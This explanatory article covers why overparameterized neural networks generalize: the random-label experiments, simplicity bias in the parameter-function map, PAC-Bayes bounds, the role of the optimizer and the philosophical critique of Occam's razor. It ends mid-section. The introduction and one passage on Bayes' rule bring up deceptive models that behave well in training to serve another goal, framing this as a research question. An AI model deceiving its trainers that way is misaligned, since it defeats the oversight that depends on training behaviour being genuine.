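# Simplicity bias as the reason neural networks generalize, and what it implies for honest and deceptive models

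## Why it is puzzling that large neural networks generalize

A neural network is a computer program whose behavior depends on many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training adjusts the parameters, usually by stochastic gradient descent, which changes them in small steps to reduce the network's errors on a set of examples. Most modern networks are overparameterized, meaning they have more parameters than training examples, and they can fit those examples in very many ways. Nearly all of those ways would be useless on new examples. Trained networks still tend to do well on them, and researchers disagree about why.

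One popular answer is that networks have a built-in bias toward simple functions, meaning those with short descriptions, and that this bias usually helps them generalize because the patterns in real data also have short descriptions. This answer is also used in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what their designers intend. A model might behave well in training for the reasons it appears to, or because doing so serves some other goal. If an honest model and a deceptive one fit the training data equally well, something else in the training process must determine which one the designers get. Arguments about which one training will produce draw heavily on an older puzzle about image classifiers.

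### Training error and test error

CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of 60,000 small color pictures, each in one of ten classes such as airplane, cat or truck. Researchers train a network on 50,000 of them and hold back the other 10,000. The network's training error is the share of the 50,000 it misclassifies after training, and its test error is the share of the 10,000 it misclassifies. Test error estimates true error, the probability of misclassifying a new picture from the same source. A network generalizes when it does about as well on new pictures as on the ones it was trained on.

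In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues trained a small version of Inception, an image-recognition network, on this task. It had 1,649,402 parameters, about 33 for every training picture. With the usual safeguards against overfitting turned off, it correctly classified all 50,000 training pictures and 85.75% of the test pictures, compared with 10% for guessing.

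Generalization is puzzling because so many functions fit the training data. Researchers here use "function" to mean the full table of a network's outputs over all the inputs considered. A function that labels every training picture correctly can still give each of the 10,000 test pictures any of ten labels. That leaves 10^10,000 functions with zero training error, and only one of them gets the whole test set right. *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2023) poses the puzzle this way and illustrates it with a toy problem that has 128 possible inputs and two labels. After training on 64 inputs, about 2 × 10^19 functions still fit. A learner that picks one of them at random does no better than chance on the other 64 inputs, but trained networks do much better when the target is simple.

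The results so far concern new data from the same source as the training data. The CIFAR-10 test pictures resemble the training pictures because someone shuffled one collection and split it. A model that does well on such data can still do badly after a distribution shift, a difference between the data it trained on and the data it is later used on. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-rays from a number of hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and to predict pneumonia from that hospital's rate of the disease, which works well only on data from the same source. An explanation of why networks do well on same-source data may not explain why they do well after a distribution shift,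 so it helps to check which one an author means by "generalization".

### What the classical theory requires

Statistical learning theory studies when a function's error on the training data is a good guide to its true error, which is its expected error on new data from the same source. As *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) explains, the theory's central theorem concerns the whole class of functions that a learner might return. The two errors are guaranteed to be close for every function in the class, whatever the source of the data, if and only if the class has finite capacity.

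Capacity measures how flexibly a class of functions can fit arbitrary labels. For problems with two labels, the standard measure is the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. Straight lines in a plane can split three suitably placed points in all eight ways but can never split four points in all sixteen, so their VC dimension is three. The number of parameters is a poor substitute for this measure, because the family of sine curves sin(αx) has one parameter and infinite VC dimension.

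The reasoning is easiest to follow for a class with a finite number N of functions. Suppose one of them has a true error above ε. The chance that it nonetheless gets m independent training examples all right is at most (1 − ε)^m, which is no more than e^(−εm). At most N functions are that bad, so the chance that any of them looks perfect in training is at most N·e^(−εm). Call the risk one is willing to run δ, set the two equal, and solve for ε. With probability at least 1 − δ, every function in the class with zero training error has

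true error ≤ (ln N + ln(1/δ)) / m.

With 2^100 functions, 1,000 examples and δ = 5%, the bound is about 7%. If the class instead contains every possible labeling of the 60,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, and there are 50,000 examples, the bound is 276%, which is useless because an error rate can't exceed 100%.

A learner that chooses from a large class of functions can still be guaranteed to generalize if it uses regularization, which means giving up some fit to the training data in exchange for a simpler function. But regularization does not explain most of Inception's performance. The network reached 85.75% test accuracy without two common regularizers, random cropping and weight decay (a penalty on large parameters), and adding them raised it to 89.05%.

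A better reply distinguishes the functions a network could express from those that training can reach. *Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2021) uses the term "effective capacity" for the size of the set of functions that training can reach in practice. Perhaps that set is small and the classical theory is right.

### The random-label experiment

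In the 2016 paper, Zhang and colleagues tested this by replacing every label in the CIFAR-10 training set with one drawn at random from the ten classes, so a picture of a dog might now be labeled an airplane. They kept the architectures and training settings the same. Training took only a small constant factor longer, even though the new labels had nothing to do with the pictures and there was no pattern to learn. The results below are for networks without explicit regularization.

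| Network | Parameters | True labels: training / test accuracy | Random labels: training / test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 100% / 85.75% | 100% / 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 100% / 76.07% | 99.82% / 9.86% |
| Plain network, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 100% / 52.39% | 100% / 10.48% |
| Plain network, one hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 100% / 50.51% | 99.34% / 10.61% |

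A larger Inception network trained on ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training pictures in 1,000 classes, reached 95.20% training accuracy on random labels. Its test accuracy was 0.11%, compared with 0.1% for guessing. The networks trained on CIFAR-10 could also fit pictures made of noise.

This result rules out the reply that effective capacity is small. Suppose training could reach only a set of functions small enough for 50,000 examples to guarantee that training error and test error are close. The guarantee would hold for any source of data, including one with random labels. Test error on random labels is bound to be about 90%, so training error should also have been near 90%, but it was zero. The same procedure that finds a good classifier on the true labels can also fit an arbitrary labeling of the whole training set.

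Even a fairly small network can be this flexible. Zhang and colleagues prove that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can fit any labels on n examples with d input numbers each. For their CIFAR-10 pictures, cropped to 28 by 28 pixels in three colors, that is 102,352 weights, about a sixteenth as many as the small Inception has.

The experiment may not undermine bounds that depend on the particular data, such as those based on how wide a margin separates the classes, as Sterkenburg and colleagues note. The classical guarantee covers the worst case over all possible sources of data, so a very flexible learner may lack that guarantee and still do well on sources that suit it. The puzzle is why ordinary photographs suit neural networks.

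### Why some inductive bias must do the work

When many functions fit the data, a learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it prefer one over another. Without such a bias, a learner has no basis for generalizing from the data. The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer published in the 1990s, show that no learner beats any other on examples outside the training set when performance is averaged over all possible targets.

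Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, illustrate this with oatmeal. A bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes eight kinds of bowl. A learner is told whether six of the kinds are tasty and must predict the other two, which can be tasty or not in four combinations. Whatever the learner predicts, it is entirely right under one combination, half right under two and entirely wrong under one, so its average error is one half. The average is the same for a learner that extends the pattern seen so far and for one that always predicts the opposite.

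How much this matters depends on the averaging. Treating all targets as equally likely assumes that the six bowls carry no information about the other two, and critics have replied that it is of little interest if all learners perform equally in such a world. Sterkenburg and Grünwald agree, and reject Wolpert's conclusion that all learners are equivalent. They keep the weaker conclusion that any learner that works from data alone does badly in some situation where another learner does well, so every such learner has a bias that suits some situations and not others. Wolpert's later restatement, *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), expresses performance as an inner product, which in effect measures the overlap between the learner and the distribution of targets it faces.

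Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, propose that the overlap between neural networks and real data is compressibility. Almost no dataset drawn uniformly at random can be compressed by much, while the datasets people care about compress very well. If networks favor compressible functions, they would match these datasets. Assessing this proposal requires a measure of simplicity.

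### Kolmogorov complexity

Compare two strings of 32 bits:

01010101010101010101010101010101

11010001101110010100001011101001

The short instruction "print '01' sixteen times" produces the first string. The second string looks like a record of coin flips, and the obvious way to produce it is to write it out in full. At 32 bits, the first program is only slightly shorter than the second, but at a million bits the first has barely grown while the second is about a million bits long.

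The Kolmogorov complexity of a string, K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program, in some fixed programming language, that outputs it. The complexity of a function, K(f), is the complexity of the string formed by listing its outputs in a fixed order of inputs. For example, a yes-or-no function of seven bits has 128 possible inputs, so its string is 128 bits long. Simple strings are rare. At most a fraction 2^(1−k) of the strings of a given length have a program k or more bits shorter than themselves, which for k = 10 is at most one string in 512.

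No algorithm can compute K for every string, because there is no general way to verify that a string lacks a short program. But compression can give an upper limit on K. A compressed file and the software that unpacks it together form a program that outputs the original string, so K can be no larger than their combined length. Mingard and colleagues approximate K with a measure from the Lempel-Ziv family of compression methods, which roughly counts the new patterns that appear as one reads the string from left to right. This measure can miss structure. For example, the binary digits of π look random to a compressor of this kind, though a short program generates them. K also depends on the choice of programming language, so the claim that networks favor simple functions is incomplete without a specific measure of simplicity.

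### Shortcuts

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built the Waterbirds dataset by combining photographs of birds with new backgrounds. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear over water and 95% of the landbirds over land, according to *Shortcut Detection with Variational Autoencoders* (2023). Only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures show a waterbird on land. A network that has learned to classify birds by background will call a duck in a forest a landbird.

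A standard network trained on this set classified every training picture correctly, including those 56, and had an average test accuracy of 97.3%. Its accuracy was only 60.0% on the combination of bird and background it handled worst. The exact figure is uncertain because the dataset wrongly labels three species of landbird as waterbirds, and *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) found that this error affects worst-group scores. The gap is too large for the labeling error to explain all of it.

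A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not in the situations the designers care about. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) notes that shortcuts are also discussed as spurious correlations, confounders or Clever Hans behavior. Unlike an ordinary overfitted rule, a rule that relies on a shortcut also does well on new data from the same source and fails only after a distribution shift. Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell stars from moons in pictures where stars always sat at the top right or bottom left and moons in the other two corners. The network learned the location, and its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes moved to other places. Shape and location both predicted the label in the training pictures, so the network had no way to learn from them that shape was the intended rule.

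Researchers disagree about whether simplicity bias explains generalization and about why networks learn shortcuts. Mingard and colleagues argue that simplicity bias and structure in the data together explain generalization, citing measurements of how often networks with random parameters compute simple functions. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that no known theorem ties the simplicity of an individual function to its performance on new data. As for shortcuts, water may well be easier to detect than a duck, in which case the bias that helps a network on CIFAR-10 could also lead it to classify by background on Waterbirds. Or the problem may be the choice of training data, in which the background nearly always predicted the correct label, rather than the bias.

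## The case that a bias toward simple functions makes networks generalize

Since 2018, the Oxford theoretical physicist Ard Louis and colleagues including Guillermo Valle-Pérez and Chris Mingard have argued that large networks generalize because of how their parameters map to functions. A typical simple function corresponds to far more parameter settings than a typical complex one, so a search through parameter settings is much more likely to find the simple one. Real data also tend to follow simple patterns, so such a function will usually generalize. If this is right, the choice of training algorithm matters less than many researchers have supposed.

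### How often random parameters compute each function

The argument starts with networks that nobody has trained. Before training, programmers set a network's parameters to random numbers, and the network already computes some function, though usually a useless one. The prior over functions, P(f), is the probability that this function is f. It equals the share of random parameter settings that compute f:

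P(f) = ∫ 1[θ computes f] · p(θ) dθ

Here θ is a parameter setting and p(θ) is the distribution from which programmers draw it. The bracketed term is 1 if the network with parameters θ computes f and 0 if it doesn't.

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, estimated P(f) for a small network by drawing its parameters at random up to 10 billion times and counting how often each function appeared. The network took seven yes-or-no inputs and gave one yes-or-no output. It had two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units, a common type that passes on positive numbers and outputs zero for negative ones. There are 2^128 such functions, about 3 × 10^38, and the network can express almost all of them.

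Across 10 billion draws, the frequencies of the functions varied over as many orders of magnitude as a sample of that size can reveal. If every function were equally likely, the sample would almost certainly not contain the same one twice. The frequencies closely followed a version of Zipf's law in which the r-th most common function has probability 1/(r · ln 2^128). By that formula, the most common function turns up about once in 89 draws. Drawing the parameters from a different distribution changed the results very little.

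### Where the bound comes from

Valle Pérez and colleagues argue that these probabilities obey an upper limit:

P(f) ≲ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

Here K(f) is a compression-based estimate of the function's complexity, and a and b are constants that depend on the network but not on the function. When a = 1, each additional bit of complexity halves the highest probability a function can have.

The formula comes from the coding theorem, which Leonid Levin published in 1974. If a computer runs a program made of random bits, any particular program of L bits comes up with probability 2^(−L). The shortest program for an output x therefore gives x a probability of at least 2^(−K(x)) by itself. Levin showed that the longer programs for x raise this probability by no more than a constant factor, so simple outputs are exponentially more likely than complex ones.

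A neural network is not a general-purpose computer, so the theorem does not apply to it directly. Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs*, derived a weaker result for any fixed rule that turns inputs into outputs. When the rule is a network architecture, the "inputs" are parameter settings and the "outputs" are functions. The derivation uses the fact that common outputs are easy to describe:

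1. Apply the rule to every possible input, and list the outputs with their probabilities.
2. Give each output a code word, with shorter ones for more common outputs. A standard method needs about 1 − log₂ P(x) bits, so an output that one input in 1,024 produces gets a code word of about 11 bits.
3. Anyone who knows the rule and the number of inputs can reconstruct the list and look up the code word. Given the rule, then, the complexity of x is at most about 1 − log₂ P(x).
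4. Rearranging gives P(x) ≤ 2^(−K(x | rule) + constant). If the rule takes far fewer bits to describe than x does, K(x | rule) is close to K(x).

The constants a and b enter when a compression measure replaces the true K. Dingle and colleagues propose this last step as an approximation, without proving it, and test it on systems unrelated to neural networks, including models of circadian rhythms and financial trading. In the folding of RNA strands 55 letters long, fewer than 0.1% of the possible shapes account for half of all sequences, and the common shapes are simple. They also tried a rule based on a large matrix of random numbers, which takes many bits to describe. It too favored fewer than 0.1% of its outputs, but those outputs were not especially simple. This is expected, because the derivation only covers rules that are themselves simple.

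The bound is an upper limit, so some simple functions may also be rare. As Valle Pérez and colleagues acknowledge, it describes what a bias will look like if there is one, but it doesn't prove that any given rule favors some outputs over others. The case for neural networks therefore depends on their measurements. In the seven-input network they studied, every high-probability function had low Lempel-Ziv complexity. The more probable functions also tended to be simpler by other measures, such as the size of the smallest logical expression for the function. The researchers then drew random parameters for a four-layer convolutional network, a type designed for images, and recorded how it labeled 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures. The more probable labelings were again simpler.

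### Why a strong bias may not be strong enough

Even if a particular simple function is much more likely than a particular complex one, a random network can still be more likely to compute a complex function, because there are so many more of them. Dingle and colleagues give this warning, but informal summaries of the research often leave it out.

The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. The chance that a random network computes some function of complexity K, P(K), is that number times P(f), the probability of each such function. If P(f) falls as 2^(−K), the two factors cancel and P(K) is the same at every level of complexity. If P(f) falls even slightly more slowly, the most complex functions dominate.

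The table below illustrates this with made-up numbers. It compares functions of complexity 20 with functions of complexity 100 under three priors.

| How P(f) depends on K | One function at K = 20 compared with one at K = 100 | All functions at K = 100 compared with all at K = 20 | Examples needed to learn a target with K = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No dependence | equally likely | 2^80 times as likely | about 100 |
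| 2^(−0.8K) | 2^64 times as likely | 2^16 times as likely | about 36 |
| 2^(−K) | 2^80 times as likely | equally likely | about 20 |

With a prior of 2^(−0.8K), each function at K = 20 is 2^64, or about 18 billion billion, times as likely as each function at K = 100. But there are 2^80 times as many functions at K = 100, so their total probability is 2^16, or 65,536, times as large.

The last column shows the effect on learning. A function unrelated to the target agrees with each yes-or-no label half the time, so about one in 2^m such functions fits m training examples. Suppose the target has K = 20. Under the 2^(−K) prior, its weight is 2^(−20) and the functions at K = 100 that still fit have a combined weight of 2^(−m), so the target outweighs them after 20 examples. Under the 2^(−0.8K) prior, the target's weight is 2^(−16) and their combined weight is 2^(20−m), so it takes 36 examples.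 A learner with no bias needs 100 examples, the number of bits in the most complex functions it considers, even though the target is simple.

Valle Pérez and colleagues make a similar argument rigorous with a result from what is known as PAC-Bayes theory. Consider a learner that picks among the functions that fit m training examples, each with a chance proportional to P(f). With probability at least 1 − δ, its expected true error ε satisfies

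−ln(1 − ε) ≤ (ln(1/P(U)) + ln(2m/δ)) / (m − 1)

where P(U) is the probability that a network with random parameters fits all the training examples. The classical bound for a finite class had the logarithm of the number of functions in place of ln(1/P(U)). Here that number doesn't matter. If random parameters fit 1,000 examples with probability 2^(−100), and δ is 5%, the error is at most about 8%, however many other functions the network could express.

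The target is one of the functions that fit, so P(U) can't be smaller than the target's own prior probability. A simple target with a high prior therefore guarantees a useful bound. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) makes the same point by counting the random draws needed to find a network that fits the data, which are relatively few when the target is simple. With random labels, P(U) is tiny and the bound is useless, as it should be. Valle Pérez and colleagues estimated P(U) for standard networks on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and found that the bounds were fairly tight and rose and fell with the true error. They had to assume that stochastic gradient descent samples roughly evenly from the parameter settings that fit.

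### Weakening the bias in the same network

Networks could have a simplicity bias and also generalize without one causing the other, so it helps to change the bias and see what happens. This is difficult with ReLU networks because their bias hardly changes with the choice of initial parameters. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025) used tanh units instead, which squash their input into the range from −1 to 1. When the initial weights of a deep tanh network are large, small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer, and the network tends to compute more complicated functions. The researchers could therefore weaken the bias by raising the standard deviation of the initial weights from 1 to 8.

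The task again had seven yes-or-no inputs, this time with a network of 10 layers, each 40 units wide. From 100 million random parameter settings, the researchers estimated P(K), the total probability of functions at each level of complexity. At a weight scale of 1, P(K) was nearly flat, so the prior canceled the growth in the number of functions with complexity. At a scale of 8, most of the probability went to complex functions. Even at that scale, the network had a very strong simplicity bias by any ordinary standard, since its simplest functions were about 10^25 times as likely as the average function.

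The researchers then chose target functions of varying complexity. For each target, they trained a network on 64 of the 128 inputs until it made no errors, then tested it on the other 64. They repeated this from 1,000 random starting points. They compared the networks with the unbiased learner, which picks at random from all the functions that fit the training inputs and so does no better than chance on the rest.

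- The network with a weight scale of 1 did well on simple targets. The functions it found were typically a little simpler than the target.
- The network with a weight scale of 8 did much worse on simple targets, and typically found functions more complex than the target.
- All three did badly on very complex targets.

So a network can be biased toward simple functions by a factor of 10^25 and still overfit. Mingard and colleagues confirmed this explanation by discarding every solution above a chosen complexity limit. For the unbiased learner, error grew steadily as they raised the limit above the target's complexity and let in more functions that fit by accident. Raising the limit made little difference for the network with a weight scale of 1, because it rarely found complex functions. In 10,000 runs with 100 training examples, that network's solutions all had a complexity below about 70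 on their Lempel-Ziv scale, while those of the network with a weight scale of 8 were all above it.

They tested for the same pattern on images, training tanh networks with layers 200 units wide on 1,000 MNIST digits or 5,000 CIFAR-10 images until training accuracy reached 100%. On both datasets, test error rose as they increased the initial weights or added layers, both of which push a tanh network toward complex functions. They measured complexity on MNIST with the critical sample ratio, the share of inputs that lie close to another input with a different predicted label. Larger initial weights made complex labelings more likely before training, as in the small network. When they made the target more complex by replacing 25% or 50% of the training labels with wrong ones, the network with the stronger simplicity bias lost much of its advantage.

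The image results are weaker evidence than the seven-input results. Because 1,000 pictures have too many possible labelings, nobody can calculate how well the functions at each level of complexity fit the data, so Mingard and colleagues argue from the similarity of the patterns. All of these experiments may also be confounded, because increasing the initial weights changes where gradient descent starts as well as the prior, and a bad starting point could hurt generalization for reasons unrelated to simplicity. One way to rule that out would be to predict the results without using gradient descent.

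### Predicting trained networks from random ones

Bayes' rule makes such a prediction possible. It says how to update the prior after seeing a training set S:

P(f | S) = P(S | f) · P(f) / P(S)

If the labels contain no noise, P(S | f) is 1 for a function that fits every example and 0 for any other. P(S) is the same for all functions. So Bayes' rule removes every function that makes a training error and scales up the probabilities of the rest by the same factor until they add to one. Drawing random parameters repeatedly and keeping only the networks that fit every example would give the same distribution.

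Two functions that both fit the data keep the relative odds they had in the prior, P(f). If real training works like random sampling, the odds between an honest and a deceptive model that gave the same outputs throughout training would depend entirely on P(f).

Mingard and colleagues used the rule to predict which levels of complexity a trained network would reach. A function with error ε fits m random examples with probability about (1 − ε)^m. A function that is wrong on 10% of inputs fits 64 examples about 0.1% of the time, while one that is wrong on half of them does so about five times in 10^20. For each level of complexity, they averaged this probability over the five functions closest to the target and multiplied the result by P(K). The average depends only on the data, and P(K) depends only on the untrained network.

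They compared the result with networks trained by gradient descent from 1,000 starting points. The predictions matched the main features of the distributions for three targets and several training-set sizes, at both weight scales. Using the closest function alone, or the closest 50, changed the predictions very little. The calculation relies on some rough approximations, and its success gives some reason to trust them but doesn't prove that they hold. The result still helps address the confound, because a formula without gradient descent predicted that the network with large initial weights would overfit.

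### Whether the optimizer supplies the bias

Many researchers would instead look for the explanation in the training algorithm. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022), a survey of this work, gives their reasoning. Networks generalize even without explicit regularization, so something else must steer them toward good solutions. Gradient descent determines which solution a network reaches, and it may favor some solutions over others. In some models, mathematicians can prove which ones it favors. For example, when a straight boundary can separate two classes, gradient descent on a standard loss function approaches the boundary with the widest margin between them. Researchers have also found that stochastic gradient descent with small batches tends to reach flat minima, where small changes to the parameters barely affect the training error, and that flat minima often go with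 better generalization. Unlike P(f), these results concern the procedure people use to train networks.

One reply is that changing the training procedure makes too little difference to explain why networks generalize. Networks still generalize when trained with ordinary gradient descent, which lacks the randomness of the stochastic version, or with methods that use no gradients. Valle Pérez and colleagues cite experiments in which networks trained with ordinary and stochastic gradient descent differed in generalization by at most a few percent.

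A more direct test compares the functions that training finds with those that random sampling would find. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues did this in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020), using a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units, trained on 10,000 MNIST images to tell odd digits from even ones. They defined a function by its labels on 100 test images, so about 10^30 functions fit the training data. Only about one in 10^25 of these makes three or fewer errors on the test images.

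The researchers trained the network a million times and recorded which function it found each time. Drawing random parameters until they fit 10,000 digits would have taken far too long, so the researchers approximated the distribution of functions this would produce with a Gaussian process, a mathematical model of how very wide random networks behave, and drew a million functions from it. The average test error was 1.88% for the trained networks and 1.61% for the random draws. The two samples had 913 functions in common, which made up 97.70% of the training runs and 99.96% of the random draws. In each sample, a few tens of functions accounted for 90% of the total. The two methods usually agreed to within a factor of ten on how likely each of these common functions was, although the average function had a probability of about 10^(−30).

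Mingard and colleagues got broadly similar results with pictures of clothing, film reviews and radar data, with convolutional and recurrent networks, and with several other optimizers. They attribute this to the fact that one function can occupy a region of parameter space many orders of magnitude larger than another's. An optimizer that starts at a random point and moves until it fits the data is then much more likely to reach one of the large regions, even if it also has some biases of its own.

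If so, the agreement should weaken when the regions differ less in size, and it does. After Mingard and colleagues randomized 20% of the training labels, trained networks had an average test error of 13.4%, compared with 5.80% for random ones. The functions that both methods found made up 99.3% of the random draws but only 24.3% of the training runs. Training still found nearly all of the likely functions, but most runs ended at an unlikely one. They attribute this to the weaker bias under noisy labels. The result still shows that gradient descent does not always behave like random sampling, and it would be risky to assume that the two match on data noisier or more complex than clean MNIST.

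The match is evidence that trained and random networks tend to find the same functions, but it doesn't show that those functions are simple. If trained networks do favor simple functions among those that fit, the preference probably comes from the architecture and not the optimizer. The evidence for such a preference comes mainly from the seven-input experiments and from a correlation on MNIST between high probability and a low critical sample ratio.

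Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) tested random sampling without the Gaussian approximation in *Loss Landscapes are all you need*. They first modified the loss function so that gradient descent found parameters with which a small network fit 11 training examples but failed on five test examples. With the normal loss function, gradient descent did not end up at such solutions. They then tried "guess-and-check", which draws random parameters until a network classifies the whole training set correctly. Its test accuracy was comparable to that of stochastic gradient descent. However, guess-and-check is practical only with very few training examples, because the chance that a random network fits them all shrinks as their number grows. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the two methods would still perform similarly on a training set of ordinary size.

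Theory can go where sampling can't. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, study a learner that picks at random, with equal probability, from all the parameter settings that fit the data. They suppose that a small ReLU network, w units wide and d layers deep, could also explain the data. If the large network has width W and depth D and the training set has n examples, they prove that the learner's error is at most on the order of

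w · d · W · D / n

leaving out constants and logarithms. A network 1,000 units wide and 10 layers deep has about 10 million parameters. If a network 10 units wide and two layers deep would do, the numerator is 200,000, so the bound can become useful long before there are as many examples as parameters. The reason is that one can build the small network into the large one in an enormous number of ways, using some units for the task and leaving many other parameters almost free. Together, these copies take up much more of the parameter space than the solutions that generalize badly. A version of the result holds even when someone has corrupted some of the labels, with a penalty that grows with their number.

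Berchenko (2024), in *Simplicity Bias in Overparameterized Machine Learning*, also argues that simplicity bias does not depend on the optimizer, but adds that it arises differently in wide, shallow networks than in deep, narrow ones. This difference may matter, because in matrix factorization, a simplified model that theorists use to study neural networks, guess-and-check provably generalizes worse as the model gets wider, and gradient descent does better. Making the model deeper instead helps guess-and-check. It is not yet known whether guess-and-check would match gradient descent in networks that are both wide and deep.

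The two explanations also conflict less than they appear to. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) argues that choosing the network with the smallest weights is a strong prior in favor of short programs. If so, a training method that keeps weights small would add its own simplicity bias. Evidence that the optimizer contributes to generalization would then count against the claim that the bias comes entirely from the architecture, but networks could still generalize because they favor simple functions.

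From the evidence so far, the architecture seems to supply most of the bias in small networks trained on clean data. The randomized-label and matrix-factorization results are both reasons not to extend that conclusion to every network.

### What the account leaves unexplained

Louis and his colleagues distinguish a first-order question, why networks with so many parameters generalize at all, from a second-order question, why one such network does better than another. Their theory addresses only the first. For that question, the relevant baseline is a learner that guesses and gets half of the yes-or-no answers wrong, so it hardly matters whether a network gets 1% or 3% wrong.

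Training settings and architecture can matter a great deal in practice. In the experiments on odd and even digits, Mingard and colleagues raised the average test error from 1.13% to 2.67% just by increasing the number of examples in each training step from 32 to 512. Quadrupling the size of the optimizer's steps brought the error back down to 2.14%. On clothing pictures, adding max-pooling, a standard component, to a convolutional network reduced the error from 2.25% to 1.96%. Max-pooling makes the best functions more probable before training, so its effect shows up when sampling from the prior. But a general preference for short descriptions doesn't explain why this particular component helps with pictures. According to the University of Oxford's account of the research, part of the answer may be that good architectures reflect symmetries in the data. A convolutional network, for example,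 treats an object in much the same way wherever it appears in the picture.

The theory also depends on the world being suitably simple. Averaged over all possible targets, these networks do no better than guessing, as the no-free-lunch theorems imply, and too strong a simplicity bias would make complex targets hard to learn. Mingard and colleagues could weaken the bias in their networks but could not strengthen it much, so they tested the claim that its strength is about right only against weaker biases. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) adds that the prior is the assumption that makes learning possible, and that Bayes' rule makes this assumption explicit but does not justify it. Researchers still have to work out which assumptions about the data the prior encodes and why they hold.

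The largest gap in the evidence concerns the systems people now use, because the experiments that support the theory most directly involve yes-or-no classification by networks that are tiny by current standards. In the 2025 paper, Mingard and colleagues write that training probably adds other useful biases, especially by letting a network learn which features of its input matter. They think much of the recent progress in models such as GPT-4 likely comes from such biases, which the optimizer produces and random, untrained networks lack.

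## Whether simplicity is enough to explain generalization

The Oxford group's measurements may explain why training tends to find simple functions. To explain generalization, we also need to know why simple functions tend to predict new data correctly. Many researchers assume that they do and call this assumption Occam's razor, after the medieval principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts. In August 2026, three philosophers, Sterkenburg and colleagues, argued that the principle has much weaker support here than it seems to.

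### The missing theorem

In classical learning theory, "simple" describes a class of functions with low capacity, not the individual functions in it. Sterkenburg and colleagues derive two rules from the theory. A learner must either choose from a simple class or use regularization to get the theory's guarantee. Neither rule assumes that the world is simple. If a simple class doesn't suit the data, the learner will make many training errors, which its designers will notice.

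Zhang and colleagues' experiments showed that overparameterized networks can generalize without following either rule. Sterkenburg and colleagues find the same reasoning in several newer explanations, including the Oxford group's. Among the functions that fit the data, training prefers some kinds, such as smooth functions or ones with short programs. Researchers interpret this as a preference for simplicity and conclude that this preference makes networks generalize.

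Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no theorem that supports the conclusion. A class can be small without containing any simple functions. Suppose someone lists 1,000 functions before seeing any data, and one of them labels 1,000 training examples correctly. By the classical bound for finite classes, its true error is at most about 1%, with 95% confidence, whether the list contains short formulas or huge tables of random numbers. A class of simple functions is always small because few functions have short descriptions, but the guarantee depends on the size of the class, not on the length of the descriptions.

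Every learner needs a bias that suits its data, as the no-free-lunch theorems show, but an unsuitable bias is harder to detect under the newer explanations than under the classical theory. In the classical theory, a suitable bias is needed only for low training error, and the gap between training error and true error is small either way. In the newer explanations, the gap depends on whether the bias suits the data. A network that can fit anything has zero training error whether photographs are labeled correctly or at random, so a wrong bias doesn't show up in its training error.

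### Simplicity depends on the language

The simplicity of a single function also depends on how one describes it. In ordinary x and y coordinates, the horizontal line y = 1 has a shorter formula than the circle of radius 1 around the origin, which is x² + y² = 1. In polar coordinates, which give each point's distance r from the origin and its angle θ, the circle has the shorter formula, r = 1, and the line becomes r = 1/sin θ.

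Kolmogorov complexity reduces the dependence of simplicity on the choice of language but doesn't remove it. A program in one language can include an interpreter for another, so a function's complexities in the two languages can differ by no more than the length of an interpreter. But interpreters can be very long. For example, a language could have a one-bit program, "0", that outputs a particular random labeling of all 60,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, while every other program is an ordinary Python program with a "1" in front. That labeling would take about 200,000 bits to write out in Python but only one bit in the new language, and every other function would become only one bit more complex.

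Nobody would choose this language, but it is hard to explain what is wrong with it without appealing to the kinds of functions that turn out to be useful. Sterkenburg and colleagues therefore count the choice of language as part of the inductive bias. Once someone has chosen a language, "simple functions generalize" becomes a substantive claim about how well that language suits the data.

The choice of simplicity measure matters less when sensible measures agree. In the Oxford group's small networks, the more probable functions were simpler by several measures, so the result doesn't seem to depend on one peculiar choice. There is less reason to expect the measures to agree for large networks.

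### A bound for individual models

The best reply to the objection is that there is a theorem about individual models. Goldblum and colleagues use it to explain why networks generalize, as does Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*. With probability at least 1 − δ, every model h satisfies

R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + √[ (K_p(h) · ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n ]

Here R(h) is the model's true error, R̂(h) is its training error, and n is the number of training examples. K_p(h) is a version of Kolmogorov complexity for languages in which no program is the beginning of another. It exceeds the ordinary version, K(h), by at most about 2 log₂ K(h), which is about 27 bits when K(h) is 10,000 bits.

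The proof is short:

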